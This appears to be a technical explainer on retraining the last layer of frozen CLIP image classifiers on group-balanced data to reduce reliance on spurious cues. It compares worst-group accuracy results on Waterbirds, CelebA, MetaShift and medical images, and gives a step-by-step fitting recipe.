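# Retraining the last layer of CLIP classifiers on group-balanced data

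## CLIP classifiers, groups and retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a method for correcting image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding or feature vector, and a head, or last layer, which is a linear classifier that turns those numbers into a score for each class. Classifiers often learn cues that accompany the right answer in the training images but don't define it. For example, a model that sorts birds by type may rely on the water or trees behind them, and a model that looks for blond hair may rely on the person's gender. The model then does well on most images but badly on those where the cue appears with a different answer.

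In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a remedy that takes little compute. It keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of images in which the spurious cue does not predict the class. They worked mainly with networks they had first trained on the task itself. Many classifiers are now built on CLIP, OpenAI's general model of images and text, and their users often freeze its encoder, leaving its weights unchanged.

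### How CLIP classifies an image

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In each batch of 32,768 image–text pairs, training increased the similarity of the true pairs and decreased the similarity of all the mismatched ones.

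Nothing in this procedure involves a fixed list of classes. The user supplies the classes afterwards, as words:

1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and run the text encoder on it. This gives one text embedding per class.
2. Run the image encoder on the image.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding, and choose the class with the highest value.

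The result is called a zero-shot classifier because it needs no labelled training images for the task. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy. This matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Putting the class name in a sentence instead of using it alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

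Written out, the calculation is a familiar one. Let *z* be the image embedding and *w*ₖ the text embedding of class *k*, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is then the dot product *w*ₖ · *z*, and CLIP gives class *k* the probability

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\, w_k \cdot z)}{\sum_j \exp(s\, w_j \cdot z)}$$

where *s* is a positive scale factor fixed during CLIP's training. This is the formula of multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, with unit-length weights and no constant term. Radford and colleagues point this out themselves: the text encoder generates the weights of a linear classifier. A zero-shot CLIP classifier therefore already has a head, whose weights happen to come from sentences. One can swap in other weights and leave the encoder alone.

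With two classes, the classifier picks class 1 whenever (*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *z* is positive, so every decision depends on a single direction in the embedding space. For "waterbird" against "landbird", that direction may point partly towards water scenery, since captions that mention gulls or pelicans tend to come with pictures of the sea. A gull in a forest would then score lower as a waterbird because of the background. A head fitted on labelled images can use a different direction. On most of the data sets that Radford and colleagues tried, the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier fitted on the same embeddings with full labels. Those are average accuracies, however, which can hide low accuracy on groups such as waterbirds in forests.

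### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Most of the vocabulary and both main benchmarks come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). A spurious attribute correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what defines it. A core feature determines the label in all data. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to, so in practice someone has to annotate the spurious attribute as well as the label.

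In the Waterbirds benchmark the label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the spurious attribute is the background (water or land). Sagawa and colleagues made the images artificially. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another, so that 95% of the training birds of each type stand on the matching background. The 4,795 training images divide into 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers against the wrong groups.)

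In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (less than 1%) show blond men. Unlike in Waterbirds, the imbalance is mainly in one class, because dark-haired men and dark-haired women are about equally common (41% and 44% of the images). Relying on gender therefore reduces accuracy mainly for people with blond hair, specifically the men.

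Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a rare group hardly counts. An invented example shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose a hair-colour classifier goes through 1,000 portraits with these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 480 | 475 | 99.0% |
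| Dark-haired women | 380 | 365 | 96.1% |
| Blond women | 130 | 117 | 90.0% |
| Blond men | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96.0%, but its accuracy on blond men, the worst group, is 30.0%. The average would be 95.7% if it got every blond man wrong and 96.7% if it got every one right, so anyone choosing between models by average accuracy would barely notice the difference.

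Real classifiers behave like this one. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks by minimising the average loss over the training set, which is known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). On new images, these networks averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%. They were at least 99.9% accurate in every group on the training images, so checking training accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The Waterbirds test set splits each bird type equally between the two backgrounds, but the reported average weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the skewed training set.

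Zero-shot CLIP has the same weakness, even though its head was not fitted to any images from either benchmark. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Its accuracy was 88.2% on average and 26.5% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and 85.9% and 27.0% on CelebA.

### Deep feature reweighting

A bird classifier might fail on waterbirds in a forest for either of two reasons. The encoder may have discarded the information about the bird, in which case no change to the head can recover it. Or the embedding may contain that information, but the head gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues set out to show that the second explanation is often correct.

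Their simplest test removed the backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds images with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. They then removed the two rare groups from the training data, so that background and bird type matched in every training image. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 38.4% on ordinary images but stayed at 94% on grey backgrounds.

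They also found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. As an invented example, if a gull contributed +2 towards "waterbird" and the forest behind it contributed −3, the total would be −1 and the answer would be wrong. Halving the weight on the background would raise the total to +0.5, giving the right answer without changing the embedding.

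Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this into a two-stage procedure. The first stage trains the whole network with ERM on all the training data. The second discards the head and fits a new one by logistic regression on a group-balanced set, which has the same number of examples from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues call this set the reweighting dataset. Because the groups are equal in size, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so the head gains nothing by using it. The broader term last-layer retraining covers any method that refits the head on held-out data while the encoder stays fixed, whether or not the groups are balanced.

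The original benchmark results, from 2022, are for ResNet-50 networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the benchmark itself. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Such a drop is expected, since the background helps on the large groups and the new head makes less use of it. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the entire network to reduce the loss of the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs group labels for the whole training set, while DFR needs them only for a small held-out set.

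Refitting the head is not always enough. Kirichenko and colleagues built synthetic images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the task was to identify the vehicle. When the digit corresponded to the correct vehicle in 99% of the training images, a refitted head could still classify the vehicle with high accuracy. When it did so in all of them, the network learned too little about vehicles for a new head to do well.

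### What changes when the encoder is CLIP

DFR's first stage trains the encoder on the task's own images. Using a frozen CLIP encoder skips that stage and leaves only a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted on frozen embeddings, here with group-balanced training data. The second stage's computation is the same as before, but the reason to expect it to work has changed. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the method succeeds only if ERM training has taught the network both the core and the spurious features. A frozen CLIP encoder is not trained on the task, so its embedding must already contain the core feature as a by-product of matching web images to their captions.

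An experiment in the appendix of Kirichenko and colleagues gives some idea of how much this can matter. They applied DFR to three kinds of ResNet-50 encoder and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Training of the encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Only the last row resembles frozen CLIP. Leaving out training on the task lowered the score by about four points on Waterbirds and fifteen on CelebA. A likely reason is that ImageNet has many classes of birds and none for hair colour, so an encoder trained on it has to distinguish a gull from a sparrow but doesn't need to record whether someone is blond. The middle row fits this explanation, since CelebA is large enough to teach an encoder about hair from scratch, while the few thousand images in Waterbirds are too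 few to teach one about birds. So the impressive Waterbirds result depends a good deal on ImageNet, while the CelebA result depends more on training the encoder on the task, which frozen CLIP doesn't get.

CLIP's pretraining is much broader than ImageNet's, and captions do mention hair colour, so the 73.1% is not a forecast for CLIP. But that breadth is uneven. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue and counting objects. A poor zero-shot score could come from the embeddings or from the text-made head. Across the study's data sets, though, zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 with the accuracy of a fully supervised linear classifier on the same embeddings, so where the zero-shot classifier does badly, there is some reason to suspect the embeddings too.

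Freezing the CLIP encoder should also avoid a problem with reusing training images. In the original setting, a head fitted on balanced images from CelebA's training set reached only 80.7% accuracy in the worst group, against 88.3% with held-out images. The encoder had already fitted the training images almost perfectly, so their embeddings were probably a poor guide to those of new images. A frozen CLIP encoder has not been fitted to any of the task's images.

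If the core feature is missing from the embeddings, or present in a form that no linear head can use, balancing the data will not help and the embeddings have to change. One can fine-tune the encoder (train it further on the task) or add an adapter, a small neural network that transforms the frozen embeddings before classification. Whether a linear head can use the core feature depends on the encoder as well as the task. When Zhu and colleagues ran DFR on frozen CLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.2% with the ResNet-50 version and 89.7% with ViT-L/14.

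## Testing whether CLIP's features are good enough

Anyone with some group-labelled images can test whether a frozen CLIP encoder records the core feature in a form that a linear head can use. The test compares two classifiers on the same embeddings:

1. Divide the labelled images into a fitting part and a test part, and run the encoder on all of them once.
2. Measure the zero-shot classifier's accuracy in each group of the test part.
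3. Fit a linear head on a group-balanced selection from the fitting part.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy in each group of the test part, and see how far the worst group has risen.

A high worst-group accuracy in step 4 is strong evidence that CLIP's features are good enough. Suppose a bird classifier used only the background. It would answer "waterbird" for some share *q* of the images with water in them, whichever type of bird they showed. Its accuracy on water would then be *q* for waterbirds and 1 − *q* for landbirds, so one of those two groups would score 50% or less. A head that reaches 85% or 90% in its worst group must therefore use information other than the background. Since the head is linear, some weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding separates the classes, and the information is called linearly readable. This information is usually the core feature, though it could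 also be another cue that nobody labeled.

The accuracy has to be measured on new images. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) took its balanced sets from validation data. In the Waterbirds validation set, the two smallest of the four groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set can have at most 532 images. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP produces 1,024 numbers per image. With more numbers per image than images, a linear head can almost always fit the set perfectly, even with shuffled labels.

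A low score is harder to interpret. The balanced set may be too small, so that the head has overfit to a few hundred images. The fitting may have gone wrong, for instance because the penalty on large weights was too strong or training stopped too early. Or the encoder may not represent the core feature, at least not linearly. Changing one thing at a time helps to distinguish these causes. If adding images or changing the penalty raises the worst group's accuracy, the features were not what limited it. If several quite different ways of fitting a head all give about the same low accuracy, the features are probably the cause.

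### Zero-shot accuracy in each group

Step 2 requires the accuracy in every group because the worst-group figure alone can mislead. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, give the zero-shot accuracy of two CLIP models in all four Waterbirds groups. Their ViT-L/14 is a variant that takes larger images (336 × 336 pixels).

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
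|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

ViT-L/14 has lower worst-group accuracy than ResNet-50, but it depends less on the background. Putting a bird on the wrong background lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 49 points for landbirds and 33 for waterbirds, compared with about 9 and 22 points for ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14's bigger problem is that it predicts "landbird" too often on both backgrounds, and it misclassifies nearly half of the waterbirds even when they are on water. A new head can correct much of this by adding a constant to the waterbird score, without using the image any differently. So when a new head raises ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy, part of the gain may be unrelated to the background.

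The same distinction may explain a disagreement about CelebA. Yang and colleagues say they left CelebA out of their results because CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men. But Zhu and colleagues found that ViT-L/14 had only 27.0% accuracy on its worst group. Both can be right if that group was blond women. The test set has 180 blond men, and no whole number of correct classifications among them gives 27.0% (48 would give 26.7% and 49 would give 27.2%). The two dark-haired groups are too large to have scored so low while the average stayed at 85.9%. That leaves the 2,480 blond women, for whom 670 correct classifications would give 27.0%.

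This is an inference from rounded figures, but if it is correct, the classifier called too few people blond, and gender was not the main problem. The wording of the text prompts also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues named gender as well as hair colour in the prompts, worst-group accuracy rose to 66.9% with the same image embeddings.

If a dataset includes outlines of the objects, one can erase the backgrounds and measure their effect directly. Dai and Joshi (2024) did this with Waterbirds in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, repeating the zero-shot test with three CLIP encoders. Accuracy rose on birds that had stood on the wrong background. With all three encoders, it fell on waterbirds that had stood on water, so some of the earlier correct answers for that group had depended on the water background.

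### Balanced heads on frozen CLIP

Zhu and colleagues compare zero-shot classification with DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and a third dataset, MetaShift. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious attribute is whether the animal is indoors or outdoors. Of the 783 cats in the training set, 630 are indoors, while 635 of the 1,037 dogs are outdoors. These are the worst-group accuracies:

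| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot | DFR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 54.2% | 73.2% | +19.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 55.0% | 80.0% | +25.0 |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 86.2% | 83.1% | −3.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 26.5% | 89.7% | +63.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 27.0% | 85.6% | +58.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 93.2% | 92.3% | −0.9 |

All the DFR scores are far above the 50% a classifier could reach using only the spurious attribute. Both encoders' features therefore contain information about bird type and hair colour that a linear head can use. The gains are largest for ViT-L/14, partly because its zero-shot scores were so low.

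Average accuracy often rose too, unlike in the original DFR experiments, where it fell. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, it rose from 88.2% to 97.8%, which is consistent with the new head correcting a general bias towards "landbird". But for ResNet-50 on the same dataset, it fell from 92.4% to 83.8%.

On MetaShift, the new head did slightly worse than the one made from text. Cats and dogs are common subjects of captioned photographs, so the class names probably already give CLIP a good head, which leaves little to gain. The loss for ResNet-50 is also only two images. The smallest test group, outdoor cats, has 65 images, and the two scores correspond to 54 and 56 correct answers. That difference is too small to justify preferring either classifier on accuracy. But where zero-shot accuracy is already good in every group, there isn't much reason to replace the head.

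It is unclear how these DFR heads were fitted. Five of the six DFR scores match, after rounding, those in an earlier paper, *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* by You, Min and colleagues, so Zhu and colleagues probably took them from there. The exception is ResNet-50 on CelebA, where You and colleagues report 82.2%. If blond men were the worst group, the difference between the two papers' scores is four people out of 180.

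Neither paper's main text says which images were in the balanced sets. Zhu et al. list DFR among the methods that use group labels in the training set, but the standard version of DFR takes its balanced set from validation data. You et al. say more loosely that DFR needs the spurious attribute for a subset of the data. The choice could matter a lot on Waterbirds, where the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A balanced set drawn from it can therefore have at most 224 images, compared with 532 from the validation set.

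Dai and Joshi also ran DFR on CLIP and got different scores. They report 85.7% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA with a vision transformer, and 80.4% and 89.8% with a ResNet. Their ResNet scores are about 7 and 10 points higher than those in the table, while their transformer's Waterbirds score is 4 points lower. They describe DFR as giving more weight to examples from under-represented groups, not as drawing equal numbers from each group, so "DFR" may refer to two somewhat different procedures.

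Heads trained with ordinary ERM vary even more. On Waterbirds, Zhu and colleagues' ERM head had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% with ResNet-50, while Dai and Joshi got 61.4% with their CLIP ResNet after only one pass through the training images. Because nominally similar heads can differ this much, a single low score is weak evidence that an encoder's features aren't good enough.

### A better head on the same embeddings

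The clearest evidence on this point comes from an ablation by Zhu and colleagues, in which they changed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The method normally infers the group labels, but in one version they supplied the true ones.

First, it has one output for each group instead of one for each class, which makes four outputs on Waterbirds. Let *z* be the image embedding, *W*<sub>g</sub> the weights for group *g*, and β<sub>g</sub> that group's share of the training images. During training, the probability of group *g* is

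$$p(g \mid x) = \frac{\exp(W_g \cdot z + \tau \ln \beta_g)}{\sum_j \exp(W_j \cdot z + \tau \ln \beta_j)}$$

where τ is a setting close to 1. After training, one drops the term with β and adds up the weights of the groups that share a class. The waterbird weights, for example, are the sum of the weights for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The result is an ordinary linear head with one set of weights per class.

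The extra term corrects for group size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the Waterbirds training images and waterbirds on land 1.2%, so with τ = 1 the term adds about −0.3 to the score of the first group and −4.4 to that of the second. This difference of about 4.1 accounts for the imbalance between the two groups, so the weights don't need to encode it. Once the term is removed, the head scores the groups as if they were equally common. A balanced set serves the same purpose but leaves out most of the images from the large groups, whereas this head can learn from all 4,795 images.

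Zhu and colleagues present the resulting classifier as the one with the lowest possible error averaged over groups. However, the optimal classifier sums the exponentials of the group scores, not the scores themselves, so adding the weights is an approximation. This approximation keeps the classifier linear, which is what matters for this comparison.

With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was as follows:

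| Dataset | Zero-shot | DFR | Head with true group labels and size correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.2% | 73.2% | 86.8% |
| CelebA | 55.0% | 80.0% | 91.5% |
| MetaShift | 86.2% | 83.1% | 91.3% |

Every column uses the same frozen CLIP ResNet-50 encoder and a linear classifier, so the gap of 8 to 14 points between the last two columns comes from how the heads were fitted and on what data. The embeddings can therefore support more than 73.2% on Waterbirds, and possibly more than the 86.8% that this particular head achieved. On MetaShift the stronger head also beats the zero-shot classifier, so DFR's small drop below zero-shot doesn't show that the embeddings lacked anything.

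The comparison does not isolate the cause of the gap, because the stronger head also used the whole training set and a different loss, and started from the zero-shot classifier's weights. But the size correction is important to the method. When Zhu and colleagues left it out of the version with inferred group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.3% to 54.4% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 29.4% on CelebA.

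They also tested whether a more flexible model would do better with ResNet-50. Replacing the linear head with a two-layer neural network lowered worst-group accuracy by just under one point on each of the three datasets. Fine-tuning the whole encoder changed it by −0.6, +0.7 and −1.3 points. If the embeddings had held a lot of information in a non-linear form, the two-layer network should have done better, and if the encoder had missed a lot, fine-tuning should have helped. However, all these runs used inferred group labels, and errors in those labels may have limited accuracy in every run.

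Dai and Joshi's images without backgrounds give another rough estimate of how accurate a classifier using CLIP's features can be. With the backgrounds erased, an ERM head reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% with the vision transformer and 87.2% with the ResNet. Their DFR heads scored 5 to 7 points lower on the ordinary images, so a background still makes the bird somewhat harder to identify, even for a head fitted to ignore it.

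### Other attributes and chest X-rays

Birds, hair colour and pets are familiar subjects for a model that learned from web images. To test a wider range, Dai and Joshi fitted a DFR head on ViT-L/14 embeddings for each of 29 CelebA attributes that correlate with gender. More than 25 of the heads exceeded 75% worst-group accuracy, and the best five exceeded 95%.

At most three attributes were at 75% or below. Dai and Joshi say the attributes range from subtle ones, such as straight hair and narrow eyes, to obvious ones, such as eyeglasses, baldness and hats. The failures were probably among the subtle ones. People may well disagree about whether someone's eyes are narrow, and noisy labels limit any classifier, so the failures need not come from the encoder. Dai and Joshi also assume that DFR is close to the best a linear layer can do, which is hard to accept given the ResNet-50 comparison above.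 But 75% is a modest standard, since a head that only just meets it still gets a quarter of its worst group wrong.

The results are much weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that You et al. included in their comparison. ERM averaged about 90% accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 18.5% with ResNet-50 and 14.1% with the vision transformer. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 60.6% and 68.1%, respectively, but lowered average accuracy to 75.0% and 76.6%. Even with this large improvement, DFR misclassified about a third or more of the worst group.

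Here the features are more likely to be the problem. You et al. also tried group DRO and two methods by Yang et al. that fine-tune CLIP's projection layers, the last step before the embedding. All three use group labels, and their worst-group accuracies were between 64% and 69% with both encoders, so four different methods stayed below 70%. Web captions rarely describe the findings in an X-ray, and Zhu et al. name X-rays as a case where CLIP's text encoder may lack the relevant knowledge. Someone may still find a better head, but for a task like this it makes sense to try an encoder trained on medical images before spending much effort on the last layer.

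Plotting CLIP's embeddings is no substitute for fitting a head to them. You et al. plotted the Waterbirds embeddings with t-SNE and UMAP, which arrange high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that near neighbours stay close together. The points separated by background and hardly at all by type of bird. You et al. took this as a sign of spurious correlation in the embeddings, but they also report that CLIP heads trained on group-balanced data reach 73% and 90% accuracy in the worst group. These results are compatible because the plots mainly reflect the largest differences between images, which in Waterbirds come from the background, while a linear head can use a direction along which the images differ only a little.

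### When the score improves but the cue remains

A head with high worst-group accuracy uses more than the spurious attribute, but it may still use that attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) investigated this in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each task and did not test CLIP.

Their medical dataset consists of skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The accuracies were:

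| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where ERM does worst, so they report a rise from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, the rise is smaller, to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

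The ERM column also suggests that patches were not the main reason for the missed cancers, since adding a patch barely changed the accuracy on malignant lesions. A likelier reason is that the training set had 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones, which favours the answer "benign". ViT-L/14 had the same kind of general bias, towards "landbird".

The DFR column is stranger, because a head that ignored patches should do about equally well with and without them. With a patch, this head was 18 points more accurate on benign lesions and 13 points more accurate on malignant ones. Le and colleagues don't test why, but the pasted patches may look different from the real ones, which could let the head recognise a malignant image by its artificial patch. Such a head would score well on this test set but might fail on a real malignant lesion next to a real patch. If the head did learn this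 cue, the balanced set replaced one spurious cue with another, which is a risk whenever someone has to manufacture a missing group.

Le and colleagues looked inside the network for any remaining influence of the patches. They used activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a score, and examined individual neurons, each of which produces one number in the embedding. Some neurons responded only to lesions and others only to patches or plain skin. DFR gave many of the patch neurons zero weight, but it kept some neurons that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR may still reach its answers partly for the wrong reasons.

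That conclusion is plausible, but examining individual neurons isn't enough to establish it. A linear head adds up all its inputs, so it can cancel a mixed neuron's response to patches by subtracting a neuron that responds only to patches. On the skin images, however, the DFR heads set 96% of their weights to zero, which leaves few neurons to cancel with. A less sparse head might remove more of the patch's influence. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that activation maps may not be accurate enough to settle the question.

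The study does not show that CLIP has this problem, but it suggests that a CLIP encoder may record lesions and patches in overlapping ways even if it was not trained on the skin images. A simple check is to add or remove patches in images the head has not seen and count how many of its predictions change.

### Choosing an encoder

The choice of encoder may matter more than refining how the last layer is fitted. To compare encoders, Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA, then applied DFR to each and compared worst-group accuracies. They did not include CLIP.

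Networks with higher average accuracy before DFR generally had higher worst-group accuracy after it, and the relation was nearly linear. It also held for satellite images, but not for chest X-rays. Vision transformers showed no clear advantage over convolutional networks, an older type that includes ResNet. The size and content of the pretraining data mattered much more than the type of network. Pretraining on ImageNet labels worked best for ResNet-50, but methods that learn by comparing images without labels came close. CLIP also learns by comparison, though between images and text, so its training method is not an obvious disadvantage.

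Training for robustness did little to improve the features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for a network trained with ERM and 90.6% for one trained with group DRO. After DFR retrained their last layers, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%. The ERM features were just as good, and group DRO's initial advantage came mostly from a better last layer.

Some of the encoders did well without training on the task. ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds with only a new head. Training it on Waterbirds as well added just 0.3 points. But ImageNet's bird classes help here too, and Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature quality. On CelebA, the best encoder reached 88.3% without training on the task and 92.2% with it. On satellite images and X-rays, training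 on the task helped every model they tried. A good Waterbirds score is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's features are good enough for a task its pretraining data rarely covered.

Zero-shot accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among CLIP encoders. Zhu and colleagues tested five of them on Waterbirds and found zero-shot worst-group accuracies from 26.5% to 54.2%. When they fitted heads with their own method, which infers the group labels, all five encoders reached between 83.5% and 87.2%. The best encoder after fitting, ViT-L/14, had the lowest zero-shot score. Computing embeddings for a few hundred images takes little compute, so it is better to fit a balanced head on each candidate encoder and compare the results.

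## Building the balanced set and fitting the head

Last-layer retraining with a frozen CLIP encoder consists of sorting images into groups, storing their embeddings and running logistic regression several times. The steps below follow Kirichenko and colleagues, but use CLIP instead of the encoder they trained on the task. The counts are for the Waterbirds validation set.

1. Define one group for each combination of class and spurious attribute.
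2. Set aside group-labelled images for fitting the head, and keep the final test images out of every later step. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, 133 waterbirds on land and 133 waterbirds on water.
3. Run the encoder once on each image, without random cropping or flipping, and store the embeddings.
4. Split the fitting images into two halves, so that each half has its share of every group.
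5. Draw a balanced set from the first half. Keep every image in the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the others. This gives about 66 images per group.
6. Fit a head to this set at each of several penalty strengths. Measure each head's accuracy in every group of the second half, and keep the strength with the highest worst-group accuracy.
7. Merge the two halves and draw ten balanced sets from all the fitting images. Each set now has 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
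8. Fit one head to each of the ten sets at the chosen strength, and average the ten heads' weights.

The first step needs a small change when groups overlap. One of Kirichenko and colleagues' datasets consists of online comments, each of which can mention several religions or ethnic groups. They assigned each comment to the smallest group that contained it. The same rule would work for photographs with several spurious attributes.

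### The objective

For two classes, give each image a label *y*ᵢ of 1 or −1. Fitting the head means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda R(w)$$

Here *n* is the number of images in the balanced set and *x*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*. The head gives that image a score of *w* · *x*ᵢ + *b* and predicts class 1 when the score is positive. The first term is the average logistic loss, which is close to zero when the scores are large in magnitude and have the right sign. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

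The two common choices for *R*(*w*) are the l1 and l2 penalties. The l1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it usually sets many of them to exactly zero. The l2 penalty is half the sum of their squares, and it shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them zero. Neither penalty includes *b*. With more than two classes, the loss uses the multinomial formula from the first section.

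Group labels only determine which images are in the balanced set. They don't appear in this objective, so any standard logistic regression program can fit the head.

### A two-feature example

To see how balancing changes the weights, suppose each embedding contains only two numbers, a bird feature and a background feature. The bird feature is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and it matches the bird's true type in 80% of the images in every group. The background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. Of the 1,000 images used to fit the head, half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

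| Group | Images | Bird feature +1 | Bird feature −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 380 | 95 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 95 | 380 |

Without a penalty, logistic regression matches its score to the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a waterbird. Of the images on water with a bird feature of +1, 380 show waterbirds and 5 show landbirds, so the odds are 76 to 1 and their logarithm is 4.33. Of the images on land with a bird feature of +1, 20 show waterbirds and 95 show landbirds, so the logarithm of the odds is −1.56.

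The first score is the bird weight plus the background weight, and the second is the bird weight minus the background weight. Solving the two equations gives a bird weight of 1.39 and a background weight of 2.94. The other two combinations of features have the same scores with opposite signs, so the constant is zero.

Since the background weight is larger, the background determines every answer. The head gets all 950 images with matching backgrounds right and the other 50 wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, but it scores 0% in both small groups.

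If we keep 25 images from each group, in the same 4-to-1 proportions, the images with a bird feature of +1 include 20 waterbirds and 5 landbirds on each background. The log-odds of a waterbird are 1.39 on both water and land, so the bird weight is still 1.39 but the background weight is zero. The new head is 80% accurate in every group, but average accuracy on the original mix of images falls from 95% to 80%.

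Real embeddings have hundreds of features, and a balanced set may have only a few hundred images, so some features will match the labels by chance in one random draw, even if they have nothing to do with birds. The penalty and the ten repeated draws both reduce the effect of these chance matches.

### Held-out or training images

As the first section described, DFR did much better on CelebA with held-out images than with images the encoder had trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar difference on the online comments, where held-out data raised worst-group accuracy from 58.0% to 70.1%. The difference was smaller on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.9%.

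If the problem is that the encoder has already fitted its training images, leaving the rare groups out of its training should help. Kirichenko and colleagues did this and then fitted heads on balanced training images, including the rare ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the encoder had seen the rare images. It also rose to 66.5% on the online comments. On Waterbirds it barely changed (89.9% and 90.2%), so the explanation doesn't fit every dataset equally well.

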